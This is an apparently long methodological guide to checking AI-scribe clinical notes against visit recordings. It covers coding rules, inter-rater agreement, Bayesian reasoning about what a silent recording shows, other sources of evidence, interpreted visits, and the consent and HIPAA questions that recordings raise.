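When a clinician proposes something and then withdraws it, the last decision counts. Fox and colleagues found that scribes have got this wrong, and a reviewer who searches the transcript for "smoking" and stops at the first match will miss any later change. Reviewers should go through the whole visit before giving a verdict.

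### An invented visit, coded line by line

The following visit and note are invented. The patient is 70 and has come about her knee. The recording is complete and lasts 9 minutes 30 seconds.

| Time | Invented transcript, with speakers described |
| --- | --- |
| 02:05 | The clinician asks, "Any falls in the past year?" and the patient answers, "One, on the back step." |
| 03:30 | Asked whether she still smokes, she replies, "About ten a day." |
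| 03:40–05:10 | The clinician tells her, "Stopping would do more for you than any tablet," and offers patches. She doesn't want them. They talk about why she started again last year. |
| 08:15 | "You haven't had the long mood form, so I'll just ask the first two questions," the clinician explains, and asks them. She answers "Not at all" to both. |
| 08:50 | The clinician suggests talking about who would decide for her if she were very ill, then sees the time: "We'll do that at your next visit." |

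The signed note has four lines on these matters, which the auditor splits into seven statements.

| Line in the invented note | Statement | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Fall-risk screening done, gait steady." | Screening done | Supported | One question about falls, with an answer |
| | Gait steady | Cannot be settled | An impression that implies no audible act |
| "Counselled on cessation for 5 minutes, declined patches." | Counselled | Supported | Clear advice to stop |
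| | For 5 minutes | Contradicted | The talk lasted 90 seconds, too short for 99406 |
| | Declined patches | Supported | The clinician offers them and she refuses |
| "PHQ-9 negative." | PHQ-9 completed, with a negative result | Contradicted | The clinician states that she has not had the full form and asks two items |
| "Advance care planning discussed." | Discussion took place | Contradicted | The clinician postpones it |

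Three of the four lines contain an unsupported statement, but only two of the four services are unsupported, because the smoking advice did take place. An audit of documented services should count services and keep details such as the number of minutes in a separate column. The PHQ-9 entry also needs a remark that the PHQ-2 took place.

### Settling doubt and measuring agreement

No set of rules covers everything people say in a clinic. "You know what I think about the cigarettes" might be advice to stop or a joke between people who have had the conversation many times. It matters most that reviewers settle such cases in the same direction each time. Berdahl and colleagues gave the doctor the benefit of the doubt throughout, and an audit that may lead to criticism of individual clinicians has good reason to do the same. The auditor can report the result both ways to show how much it depends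 on that choice. If 30 of 200 services are clearly unsupported and another 10 are doubtful, the unsupported share is 15% with the benefit of the doubt and 20% without it. When a new kind of case comes up, the team should write a rule for it and apply the rule to the cases already coded.

Berdahl and colleagues also kept the people who coded the notes from seeing the observations, and vice versa. An auditor can partly copy this by having a single reviewer list the services on the recording before opening the note. Reading "counselled on cessation" first makes it easier to interpret an ambiguous remark as counselling.

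Two reviewers test whether the rules work by coding the same services without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose they code 100, leaving aside any that cannot be settled.

| | Reviewer B: supported | Reviewer B: unsupported | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Reviewer A: supported** | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| **Reviewer A: unsupported** | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 88 of the 100 services. But one marks 85% of services as supported and the other 87%, so they would often agree even if they assigned their verdicts at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement, which is 0.85 × 0.87 for "supported" plus 0.15 × 0.13 for "unsupported", or 0.759 in total.

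kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa for these reviewers was about 0.5. That should worry the auditor because the table shows that they agreed on only 8 of the 20 services that at least one of them marked as unsupported.

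Percentage agreement alone doesn't show how much agreement would be expected by chance. Berdahl and colleagues reported 91.8% agreement between two reviewers who extracted symptom questions from the audio of 20 randomly selected visits, but gave no kappa. If each reviewer had answered "yes" half the time, 91.8% would correspond to a kappa of 0.84. If each had answered "yes" nine times in ten, it would correspond to 0.54. But kappa can be low when nearly all services are supported, even if the reviewers disagree on very few. An audit report should therefore include the full table of both reviewers' answers along with percentage agreement and kappa.

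The auditor should calculate agreement separately for each service, since reviewers may agree on fall-risk questions but constantly disagree about advance care planning. Low agreement usually means the minimum is unclear, and the auditor should then rewrite the question and test it on new cases. High agreement doesn't prove the reviewers are right, because two people can consistently apply the same bad rule.

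### Whether to judge the quality of the counselling

So far the questions have been about whether a service took place. An auditor with a recording could also ask whether the service was any good.

There is a case for assessing more than whether the service occurred. Under the minimum for tobacco, a clinician who says "you should stop, you know" while leaving the room gets the same verdict as one who spends eight minutes on the patient's last attempt to quit. CMS's measure cites evidence that more intensive help goes with higher quit rates. Clinicians also learn what to say to pass an audit that checks only for occurrence, and a clinic could reach 100% support with one memorised sentence.

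The argument against judging the quality of counselling is that the statement under audit is usually only that counselling occurred. A clinician who gave brief advice and wrote "counselled" has written something true, and brief advice is enough to meet the measure. It can also help patients, since the measure cites evidence that interventions of under three minutes raise abstinence. Quality is also harder to judge from one visit. "Still thinking about it? You know where I am" sounds perfunctory, but may be the right follow-up to a long conversation a month earlier. Reviewers are likely to disagree more about such cases than about whether anyone mentioned quitting.

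The verdict should depend only on whether the service occurred, because a note that counselling took place is true even if the counselling was poor. If the note or the code includes a standard, such as 16 minutes or an explanation of advance directives, the service must have met that standard to count as having occurred. A clinic interested in quality can score the supported services afterwards on a separate scale. For tobacco counselling, it could use the five steps in the US Public Health Service's guideline: ask about use, advise quitting, assess willingness, assist the attempt and arrange follow-up. A clinician who only asks and advises would then have a true note and a score of two out of five.

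## What a recording cannot settle, and what other evidence can

When the auditor can't hear a documented service on the recording, the choice between "no support found" and "cannot be settled" depends on how likely the recording would have been to capture the service if it took place. A recording is much more likely to capture spoken advice than a paper questionnaire.

### What silence is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on this. The auditor needs two figures: the share of documented services that took place (p), and the share of those that leave a trace on the recording, which we can call the capture rate (c). If a recording never contains a service that didn't happen, then

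probability that the service was not done, given silence = (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − c)]

We set p to 85%, the share of chart entries that were true in the 160 actor visits. We use invented capture rates of 96% for smoking advice and 20% for a paper questionnaire, which the clinician only sometimes mentions aloud.

| Of 1,000 documented services | Smoking advice | Paper questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- |
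| Done and on the recording | 816 | 170 |
| Done but not on the recording | 34 | 680 |
| Not done | 150 | 150 |
| All silent recordings | 184 | 830 |
| Share of silent recordings where the service was not done | 82% | 18% |

Before listening, the auditor would have put the chance of a false entry at 15% for each service. If the service isn't heard on the recording, that chance rises to 82% for the advice but only to 18% for the questionnaire.

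One silent recording is a poor basis for accusing anyone, because the capture rate has to be high before silence is strong evidence. With p at 85%, the capture rate must exceed 82% before a silent recording makes it more likely than not that the service didn't happen, and it must reach about 99% for the auditor to be 95% sure. The clinician's reliability also matters. If 98% of a careful clinician's entries about smoking advice are true, then in two out of three of her silent recordings, she gave the advice and the microphone missed it.

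An auditor can estimate a capture rate from visits where evidence other than the recording shows that the service took place. If a clinic has 50 completed tablet questionnaires and 10 of the matching recordings contain a mention of the questionnaire, the capture rate is 20%. She shouldn't borrow a figure from another service or setting, since Hrisos and colleagues found in their review that even video can capture some actions far better than others. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes outpatient consultations of about two minutes in noisy rooms, where relatives speak for the patient and staff interrupt. Jaiswal and colleagues found no large public collection of real Indian consultations on which to test a scribe, so a capture rate for those clinics would have to be measured there.

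The formula is also valid only if reviewers don't mistake other talk about a service for the service itself. Fox and colleagues describe a visit in which a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the scribe recorded the advice as given in the current visit. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "aspirin" might accept that record.

### Examinations and measurements

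Some clinicians talk through an examination and others work in silence. Several of those interviewed by Guo and colleagues had begun to narrate their examinations so that the scribe would include them, one by saying "Okay, I'm doing a rectal exam". A physician in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* wanted a scribe that didn't require this, because saying the examination aloud felt "a little bit awkward". How often recordings capture an examination therefore depends as much on the clinician as on the examination. An auditor should listen to several of a clinician's other visits before drawing conclusions from a silent one. Even then, an instruction such as "deep breath in" only suggests that the clinician listened to the lungs.

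Measurements sometimes leave better evidence. A blood pressure monitor or ECG machine that sends its readings to the health record timestamps each one. A typed number is weaker evidence because it may not have been measured in the clinic. In one note that Fox and colleagues examined, a temperature the patient had taken at home appeared among the vital signs as a clinic measurement, and the scribe had wrongly recorded it as 13.7°C.

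Most hands-on examinations use no device that stores data, so the best evidence of them comes from an observer in the room. Berdahl and colleagues had two observers document the examination for 53 of their emergency patients, and the observers' records agreed 96.8% of the time. Observers are expensive, though, and can't be used to check visits that have already happened.

### Questionnaires and work by other staff

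Clinics often arrange depression screening so that it takes no time from the visit. In *Increasing and maintaining rates of standardized depression screening in youth*, nurses and front-desk staff at a rheumatology clinic handed young patients a questionnaire on a tablet at check-in, and the patients finished it before seeing the provider. The clinic in *A pilot study of participatory and rapid implementation approaches* tried tablets for five days, four in the waiting room and one in the examination room. Austin, Sangameswaran and colleagues (2020), in *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe a health system that collected the PHQ-9 through its patient portal, outside the visit. A recording that starts when the clinician walks in will contain no evidence of this screening unless someone mentions the result.

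The completed form is the best evidence here, particularly if the system saved the nine answers separately along with the time. However, nurses in the rheumatology clinic collected the tablets and uploaded the results by hand, so a time in the health record might be the upload time. A saved form also doesn't show who filled it in, and it may have been a parent or spouse.

The same formula applies to a missing form. Its absence is strong evidence that nobody completed one if the clinic screens only by tablet and the software saves every form, but weak evidence if staff also hand out paper forms and throw them away after entering the score.

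When a nurse or medical assistant asks questions before the recording begins, the auditor can look for that person's entry in the record and check it against the audit log, which the health record system generates automatically. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, the log shows who used the system, when and from where, what they viewed or changed, and how an entry was edited. An assistant's fall-risk entry at 9:05 would explain why a recording that began at 9:12 has no question about falls.

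But a log entry doesn't prove that the worker assessed the patient. The sample log in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* has a row for a worker saving data to a flowsheet (a grid for repeated measurements) and another, seven minutes later, for the same worker copying flowsheet data forward. Copied values may come from an assessment on an earlier day. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* warns that clinicians and researchers have to interpret log entries and check their conclusions against what people did.

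Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, timed 101 visits to nine primary care physicians and compared the results with timings derived from the audit log. The two differed by less than 0.8 minutes, but the researchers had used the same visits to refine their method, so the agreement may somewhat overstate its accuracy. The log also had no entry for the physician entering or leaving the room, since neither involves the computer. The researchers called these gaps "black holes" and filled them with random draws from the durations they had observed. That is reasonable for an average over thousands of visits, but an auditor can't use it to establish when the physician entered the room for a particular visit.

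### Pauses, missed speech and second visits

A patient may refuse a recording or ask the clinician to pause it, and she is more likely to do so when the conversation turns to her mood, her drinking or trouble at home. Quality measures cover some of these subjects. If a paused recording contains no depression screen, the screening may therefore have taken place during the pause.

The scribe's own log may show when the recording stopped and restarted. If it doesn't, the auditor can compare the length of the recording with the length of the visit, although the black holes make this imprecise. Either method gives the length of the gap but not what anyone said in it. The length alone can still settle some cases, since ten minutes of counselling can't fit into a 30-second pause. After a six-minute pause, the auditor should give the verdict "cannot be settled" for any short service that might have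 fitted into it, and keep such cases separate when estimating a rate.

The microphone doesn't clearly pick up some speech, such as advice the clinician gives in the corridor or from behind a curtain. The auditor should listen to the audio before concluding that nothing was said, because speech recognition can miss words that a person can make out. Berdahl and colleagues placed their two recorders in different parts of the room, which helps capture speech from across the room but not from the corridor.

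One note may also cover more than one contact. In the emergency departments, doctors returned to the same patient several times, and the observers had instructions to go in with them each time. A clinic patient might have a visit in the morning and a telephone call about her results in the afternoon, and the clinician might write up both together. Before giving any verdict, the auditor should list the day's contacts from the appointment schedule and the room and call logs, then check for a recording of each. A call log shows that someone connected and for how long, so it can rule out ten minutes of counselling in a 40-second call. It can't establish what anyone said in a 15-minute call, or even that the patient picked up.

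### Interpreted visits

When a visit uses an interpreter, a recording can seem to support a service the patient never received. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five scenarios in English and Spanish and planted 20 interpreter errors in them. Three Spanish-speaking medical students played the patient, clinician and interpreter. The researchers then ran the audio through two commercial scribes and counted how many errors appeared in the notes.

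| Interpreter errors carried into the note | Scribe A | Scribe B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All errors | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Errors in interpreting the patient | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Errors in interpreting the clinician | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Both scribes mostly followed the English. When the interpreter mistranslated the patient, the error carried into the English and usually into the note. When the interpreter mistranslated the clinician, the clinician's original English was still on the recording. However, scribe A twice recovered a symptom that the patient had mentioned in Spanish and the interpreter had left out.

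Interpreting errors that the notes did not reproduce should worry an auditor more. In one scenario the clinician advised two tablets of a painkiller every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six hours. Rabotin and colleagues rightly counted this as an error that had not spread, since the notes matched the clinician's words. But scribe B's note recorded that the patient "was advised" to take the tablets every six hours, when she had been told every four.

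Another clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the blood, the patient answered no, and both notes listed black stools as denied too. A reviewer who knows only English would hear the full question followed by a "no" and mark the statement as supported. The researchers counted such cases as errors carried into the note. Without them, the totals would fall to 9 of 20 and 11 of 20.

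The study is small and scripted, and it used scribe versions from August 2025. The researchers had no access to the intermediate transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether a scribe had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it and then discarded it. The study can't give a rate for real clinics, but it is enough to justify having a bilingual reviewer listen to interpreted visits in both languages to check whether the service reached the patient. If the interpreter left out the advice, the documented counselling is unsupported, and the audit should attribute this to the interpreting, not the clinician. The reviewer can't check this if the interpreter was on a headset and half of the exchange is missing from the audio. The interpreting company's log would show only that a session took place and how long it lasted.

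### Reasoning, gestures and feelings

People who know each other well leave a lot unsaid. A clinician interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* had talked with a patient about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. Both knew the patient had metastatic cancer, but neither mentioned it, so the scribe left it out of the note. If the clinician had added it, an auditor with only the recording would have found no support for the most important fact in the note.

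Earlier notes can confirm a known diagnosis, but a clinician's new reasoning is harder to check. An order for a thyroid test suggests that the clinician suspected a thyroid problem, but clinicians also order tests out of habit or as part of a standard set. An order made after the visit may also reflect something the clinician thought of later. Statements such as "considered thyroid disease" are therefore best left out of the audit.

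Negative findings need closer reading. "No tremor" may come from looking at the patient's hands, while "denies tremor" implies that somebody asked, though not necessarily in those words. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* describes a clinician who asked whether the patient could hear any voices and was pleased that the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". It also cautions that the same phrase could appear when nobody had asked. An auditor should confirm that somebody asked about the symptom, but accept any wording of the question.

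Audio also misses gestures. When a patient points and says that it hurts "over here", the recording can't confirm that the pain was in the left knee unless the clinician repeats the location aloud, as some now do for the scribe's benefit. Rebecca Andrews, a physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, says that scribes also leave out body language and hesitation, which clinicians notice. Usually no other record supports a note that the patient "appeared anxious", so the auditor should set it aside with the rest of the non-verifiable text.

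### Asking the patient

Patients can report on parts of the visit that the microphone missed, but they remember some services better than others. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a systematic review of research in low- and middle-income countries, found that patients tend to remember being asked about a troublesome symptom and what was physically done to them. They remember advice less consistently. In *The exit interview as a proxy measure of malaria case management practice*, patients reported 96% of the advice that observers heard on how to take a medicine, but only 36% of the advice on its side effects. In *Can women's reports in client exit interviews be used*, a study of antenatal care in Malawi, women reported less than 80% of what observers had recorded for half of the items, all of which were counselling.

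The survey also has to be prompt. In *Breast cancer patients' recall of receiving patient assistance services*, nearly all the women who had been given information materials remembered them after two weeks, but far fewer did after six months. By then only a third of those who had contacted an assistance programme remembered doing so.

How much a patient's answer adds can be worked out from an Australian study in the review by Hrisos and colleagues. Researchers there posted questionnaires within two days of the consultation. Patients reported 92% of the smoking advice on the tapes, and 82% of those who had received no advice correctly reported none. Apply those figures to the 184 silent recordings in the smoking example, where 34 patients had received advice and 150 had not:

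| Patient's answer | Advice given | No advice given | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes, I was advised" | 31 | 27 | 58 |
| "No, I wasn't" | 3 | 123 | 126 |

When the recording contains no advice, a patient's "no" nearly settles the matter, because 123 of the 126 patients who give that answer received none. After a "yes", it is about equally likely that advice was or wasn't given, which is enough reason to change the verdict to "cannot be settled". The calculation assumes that patients are no more likely to forget advice the microphone missed than advice it recorded. That is doubtful, since a few words at the door are hard to record and easy to forget. Patients who return a questionnaire may also remember more than those who don't.

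### Scribes that also use video

An AI scribe with a camera would capture some of what audio misses. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from smart glasses and Google's Gemini model. Ten pharmacists wore the glasses while they took medication histories from simulated patients, with the medicine packets on hand. The researchers adjusted the model's instructions using 10 recordings, then tested the model on another 100, first with video and sound and then with sound alone.

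| Information in the history | Correct with video | Correct with audio only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine name | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for taking it | 99% | 99% |
| All 2,160 items | 98% | 81% |

With audio alone, the scribe left out 358 items, compared with 10 when it had video. Almost all of the difference came from information that people read off a packet without saying it aloud. Patients had to explain aloud why they took a medicine, so the camera made no difference there. An auditor can use the audio-only results as rough capture rates. If a tablet's strength is missing from a recording, that is almost no evidence that it was missing from the encounter, but a missing reason for taking the tablet is strong evidence.

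The comparison probably favours video, because the researchers had tuned the instructions on video recordings and accept that audio might have done better with similar tuning. The lighting was also good, the labels were new, and every simulated patient had the packets available. Video reduced invented or incorrect entries less clearly, from 52 to 36, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .063). One of the 36 gave a reason for taking a medicine, although nobody had mentioned a reason.

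The system also produced a report with still images of the packets and a verbatim transcript, and reviewers could resolve all 10 omissions from these. An auditor would find such a report useful. But the study covered only medication histories, so it can't show how much of a physical examination the glasses would capture. Patients may also be less willing to agree to a camera than to a microphone.

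### When the type of visit rules a service out

An auditor doesn't need to interpret silence when the documented examination was impossible. Nobody can listen to a chest or press on an abdomen over the telephone, so a note that documents either is false if the call was the only contact. Fox and colleagues tested three scribes and verified 42 findings of this kind, which they estimate to be about 13 distinct errors, in notes that two of them wrote on 10 consultations. In one call, the clinician explained that they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't, and the note still described the rash under physical examination.

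These figures are counts, not rates. The researchers had no reliable labels for which of their other consultations were remote, so they couldn't say how many telephone visits the scribes had written up correctly.

A clinic that does label its visits could search for such notes without listening to the recordings. It would first have to check the labels, because a visit booked as a call may turn into one in person, or the patient may come in later the same day. It would also have to consider the wording of each note. "Temperature 37.9 on home thermometer" is a legitimate entry after a telephone call, and "rash on forearm" may be one after a video call, where the clinician can see the patient but not touch them. Counselling and questionnaires read aloud can also be done by telephone, and because both are spoken, the audio can show whether they took place just as well as it could in a clinic.

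### Which services audio can decide

The table assumes a complete and clear recording of a visit without an interpreter.

| Documented service | How far audio can decide it | Best other evidence | Weakness of that evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands-on examination in a telephone visit | Fully: the visit type rules it out | Appointment schedule and call log | Wrong label, or a second visit that day |
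| Counselling on smoking, alcohol or diet | Nearly always | Patient survey within days | Patients forget brief advice or report advice from elsewhere |
| Advance care planning | Nearly always, including its length | Signed directive in the record | The form is optional and may date from an earlier visit |
| Questionnaire that the clinician reads aloud | Nearly always | Saved answers to each item | Someone may have entered them later |
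| Fall-risk question | Well if the clinician asks it, not at all if a nurse asked earlier | Nurse's entry and audit log | Staff can copy old values forward |
| Referral or prescription | The discussion, but not the order itself | Time-stamped order | Doesn't show that anyone discussed it |
| Blood pressure and other measurements | Only if someone speaks the reading | Reading sent by the device | Typed values may come from home or an earlier visit |
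| Hands-on examination in person | Only if the clinician narrates it | Observer or video | Costly, intrusive and impossible to add afterwards |
| Questionnaire on paper, tablet or portal | Hardly at all | Saved form with its completion time | Time may be that of the upload; someone else may have answered |
| Unspoken reasoning and impressions of mood | Not at all | Earlier notes and orders | Orders may reflect habit |

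## Consent, privacy and how long recordings are kept

An auditor can check a note against the visit only if the recording still exists and she is legally allowed to listen to it. Many clinics delete recordings within weeks, and patients usually agree to be recorded so that the clinician can write the note, not so that someone else can check it. A clinic that plans an audit should settle its consent wording and retention period before it records any visits, because it can't recover deleted audio and would struggle to contact every patient afterwards to ask for consent.

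### What clinics do with recordings today

Penn Medicine, a health system based in Philadelphia, routinely deletes its audio recordings after "a short time", according to its *Ambient documentation (AI scribe) frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, which doesn't give a number of days. Penn Medicine doesn't save the recordings in the chart or treat them as part of the official medical record. The care team, authorised staff and approved technology providers may have access to patients' information. This could include an auditor on the staff, although the page describes the recordings only as a help with documentation.

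The Permanente Medical Group kept no audio from a ten-week trial described by the law firm Parsons Behle. In the trial, 3,442 physicians used a scribe for more than 300,000 visits. During one visit, a physician mentioned scheduling a prostate examination, and the scribe recorded the examination as already done. If the physician had signed that draft without reading it, an auditor would have had no recording to check it against.

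In other cases, the vendor holds the audio. A patient suing Sharp HealthCare in San Diego alleges that the clinic told him his recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* describes a suit filed in November 2026 against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, in which a mother alleges that the vendor kept recordings or transcripts and used data from visits to improve its commercial models.

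Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* that Abridge, the vendor in the Sharp case, agrees on privacy terms separately with each client, so two clinics with the same scribe may have different rules. UTHealth Houston advises clinics to ask a vendor whether and for how long it retains audio, and whether it trains models on the recordings.

Vendors may also have rights over de-identified patient data. In *The AI Scribe in Your Doctor's Office*, Liester quotes terms that let the vendor Freed sell anonymous data drawn from its users. A clinic could therefore delete the audio it needs to check its notes while its vendor keeps data from the same visits.

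### Consent to the recording and to the audit

US law on recording conversations varies by state. More than a dozen states require everyone in a conversation to agree before it is recorded, according to Mondaq's *Ready, Set, Press Pause*, so a relative who joins the patient's visit must agree too. Other states have rules specific to scribes. PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* reports that Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure before recording, while Rhode Island requires notice to the patient and a review of the note.

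Clinics also differ in how they ask for consent. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it obtains written consent once a year and verbal consent from everyone in the room at each visit. Liester cites a September 2026 survey in which most private-practice providers with scribes asked patients only once and 17% never asked, though these figures are second-hand.

A patient who has agreed to the scribe may not have agreed to an audit. Abridge suggests that clinicians describe it as "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note", which doesn't mention that a reviewer may listen later.

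US federal law normally lets a participant record a conversation, but not for the purpose of committing a crime or a civil wrong. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, Gerke and Simon (2025) describe *US v. Hollern*, in which a chiropractor's patients had signed forms that allowed him to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to persuade patients to accept long courses of treatment, preferably paid for in advance. A court convicted him under the Federal Wiretap Act because he did not have proper consent.

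The case shows that a signed consent form may not cover every later use of a recording. It doesn't establish that an internal accuracy check, which is very different from a sales course, is illegal. A clinic can reduce the risk by adding a sentence to its consent request, such as "Our staff may also listen to some recordings to check that our notes are accurate." The clinic should let patients accept the scribe and refuse the audit, though it then has to consider whether those who refuse differ from the rest.

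Consent can be reluctant as well as incomplete. Gerke and Simon discuss a hypothetical patient who at first refuses recording because she wants to ask about her cannabis and mushroom use. Her doctor tells her that he relies on the technology and asks whether something specific concerns her. She gives in, and then doesn't raise her drug use. A recording of that visit would accurately capture what was said, but being recorded changed what she was willing to discuss.

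If a patient withdraws consent partway through a visit, the clinician can stop the scribe, but the clinic still holds what was already recorded. The auditor should leave that recording out unless the patient has agreed to its use.

### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp in San Diego Superior Court on 26 November 2025 over recording without consent and false documentation. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) describes his allegations that Sharp began using Abridge in April 2025 and recorded him at a clinic in July without telling him. He alleges that he found out when he read his notes, which included statements that he had been told about the recording and had consented, and that the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording when he complained.

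The suit alleges that the software inserted such statements automatically and that the clinic may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. Sharp told reporters it could not comment on pending litigation. News outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling or settlement.

If they are true, the consent statement is a case of "documented, not done". An auditor can rarely tell from the recording whether the patient consented, because clinicians usually ask before they start recording. Clinics can have clinicians confirm consent again once the recording is running, so that auditors can check the statement. UTHealth Houston also suggests looking for notes that report the use of a scribe even though the patient declined it.

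An auditor who finds a recording made without consent should stop and consult a lawyer before using it. The Federal Wiretap Act covers the use of unlawfully intercepted conversations as well as the interception, as Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) notes. Potter Handy, a law firm, filed that complaint in April 2026 for patients of two other Californian health systems that use Abridge, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. It describes the sums that patients can claim:

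| Law | Conduct | Damages, as the complaint describes them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if greater |
| California Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Negligently releasing medical information | $1,000 without proof of harm, plus any actual damages |
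| Federal Wiretap Act | Unlawfully intercepting, using or disclosing a conversation | Up to $10,000 |

If 100,000 patients were each unlawfully recorded once, the first of these would come to $500 million. Sharp may defeat the claim or settle for much less. But the liability comes from making the recording, so deleting the recording a month later doesn't remove the liability.

It is also unsettled whether the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) treats a vendor as the clinic's tool or as an outsider listening in. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that a federal judge chose the "capability" approach, under which the answer depends on whether the vendor could use the conversations for its own purposes. *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in October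 2026 a California federal judge dismissed claims that Google had broken the same law by training its AI through customer-service software it supplied to Home Depot. Neither case involved a clinic, but a contract that stops the vendor from reusing recordings would reduce the grounds for such claims.

### What HIPAA lets an auditor do

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on the privacy of health information. It lets clinics use patient information for "health care operations" without asking the patient's permission. The eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* lists quality assessment, the evaluation of practitioners' performance, and auditing, including fraud detection and compliance programmes, among these operations. A clinic's audit of its own notes fits comfortably within this definition.

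The same audit can become research if its main purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge. A clinic that listens to 200 recordings to find which of its templates contain false statements is carrying out operations. If it mainly aims to publish how often clinicians in general document advice they never gave, it is doing research and normally needs either the patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board. An audit that counts as operations must still comply with state recording law and with what the clinic told patients when it asked for consent.

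HIPAA also requires clinics to make reasonable efforts to use only the minimum information necessary. A reviewer needs the whole recording to conclude that the clinician gave no smoking advice. The clinic can still limit how many visits it samples, how many people hear them and how much of the rest of the chart those people open, since checking for smoking advice doesn't require the patient's entire history.

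**The vendor contract.** A scribe vendor that handles patient information for a clinic is a "business associate" and may use the information only as its contract or the law allows. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, contains model wording. If the contract covers only the drafting of notes, the clinic should amend it before asking the vendor to help with an audit. An audit needs terms on four matters:

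- who may open the audio, transcripts and drafts, and whether the clinic may export them
- how the clinic can stop the automatic deletion of selected visits
- whether the vendor may de-identify the data and what it may then do with the result
- what happens to the data when the contract ends

The contract must require the vendor to return or destroy patient information, if feasible, when the contract ends. A clinic that agrees to destruction will lose any audit sample stored on the vendor's servers when it changes vendors, so it should ask for the sample back.

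De-identification rarely solves the privacy problem for audio, because removing the patient's name from the file isn't enough. HIPAA treats biometric identifiers as identifying information, and Gerke and Simon point out that a clinic might also need technology that alters the patient's voice.

### When a patient may request the recording

Patients have a right under HIPAA to see and copy their "designated record set", which includes medical and billing records and any other records that a clinic uses, even in part, to make decisions about individuals. The right lasts as long as the clinic maintains the information in that set, according to the regulation as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§164.524 Access of individuals to protected health information* (2026).

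Audit files may fall outside patients' right of access under HIPAA. Privacy Daily's *HHS Updates Publishes New Guidance on HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2025) reports that patients have no right to certain quality assessment records, because clinics don't use them to make decisions about individuals. According to HHS guidance quoted in Holland & Hart's *HIPAA Patient Access and Designated Record Sets*, a hospital's peer-review files and practitioner evaluations might also be excluded.

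The status of the recording itself is less certain. The AMA describes one of the first rulings, *Raphael v. Mantei*, in which a patient of the Vancouver Clinic in Washington State asked for the recording of a telehealth visit that the physician had ended by withdrawing as her doctor. On 7 August 2026 a trial judge ruled that state law exempted the recording because the clinic used it for an "administrative purpose", helping physicians prepare the note. The AMA had filed a brief supporting that outcome.

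That decision applied a Washington statute, and another court could disagree. The statute also exempts information that a clinic compiled and uses solely for quality assurance or peer review, so auditing a recording wouldn't obviously give patients a right to access it. The argument against access is weaker once the clinic acts on what it hears. Suppose an auditor discovers that a patient's note documents a PHQ-9 she never had, and the clinic corrects the chart and calls her in for screening. The clinic has then used the recording to make a decision about her, which is close to the wording of the federal definition.

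A recording that is exempt from patients' access requests can still be subject to discovery in a lawsuit. Courts can order the parties to hand over relevant evidence, and a clinic that expects litigation has to preserve it, even if that means suspending automatic deletion. The AMA argued in its brief that scribe recordings should also be protected from discovery, but the ruling it won was about patient access.

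Many states protect the work of peer-review committees from disclosure in court. The details vary, but these laws generally cover a committee's deliberations and findings, not documents created for another purpose. A clinic that runs its audit through such a committee may therefore be able to protect the audit's findings. The recordings are harder to protect because the clinic made them to write notes.

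### Mental health and substance use

HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which are a mental health professional's notes on the contents of a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the record. Most uses of them require the patient's authorisation, even for health care operations. The definition covers notes "recorded (in any medium)", so a clinic could argue either way about whether it covers a separately stored recording of therapy. It excludes session times, test results and summaries of the treatment plan, which an auditor could still check. State law may be stricter, and Mondaq singles out Illinois for its rules on AI scribes and mental health information.

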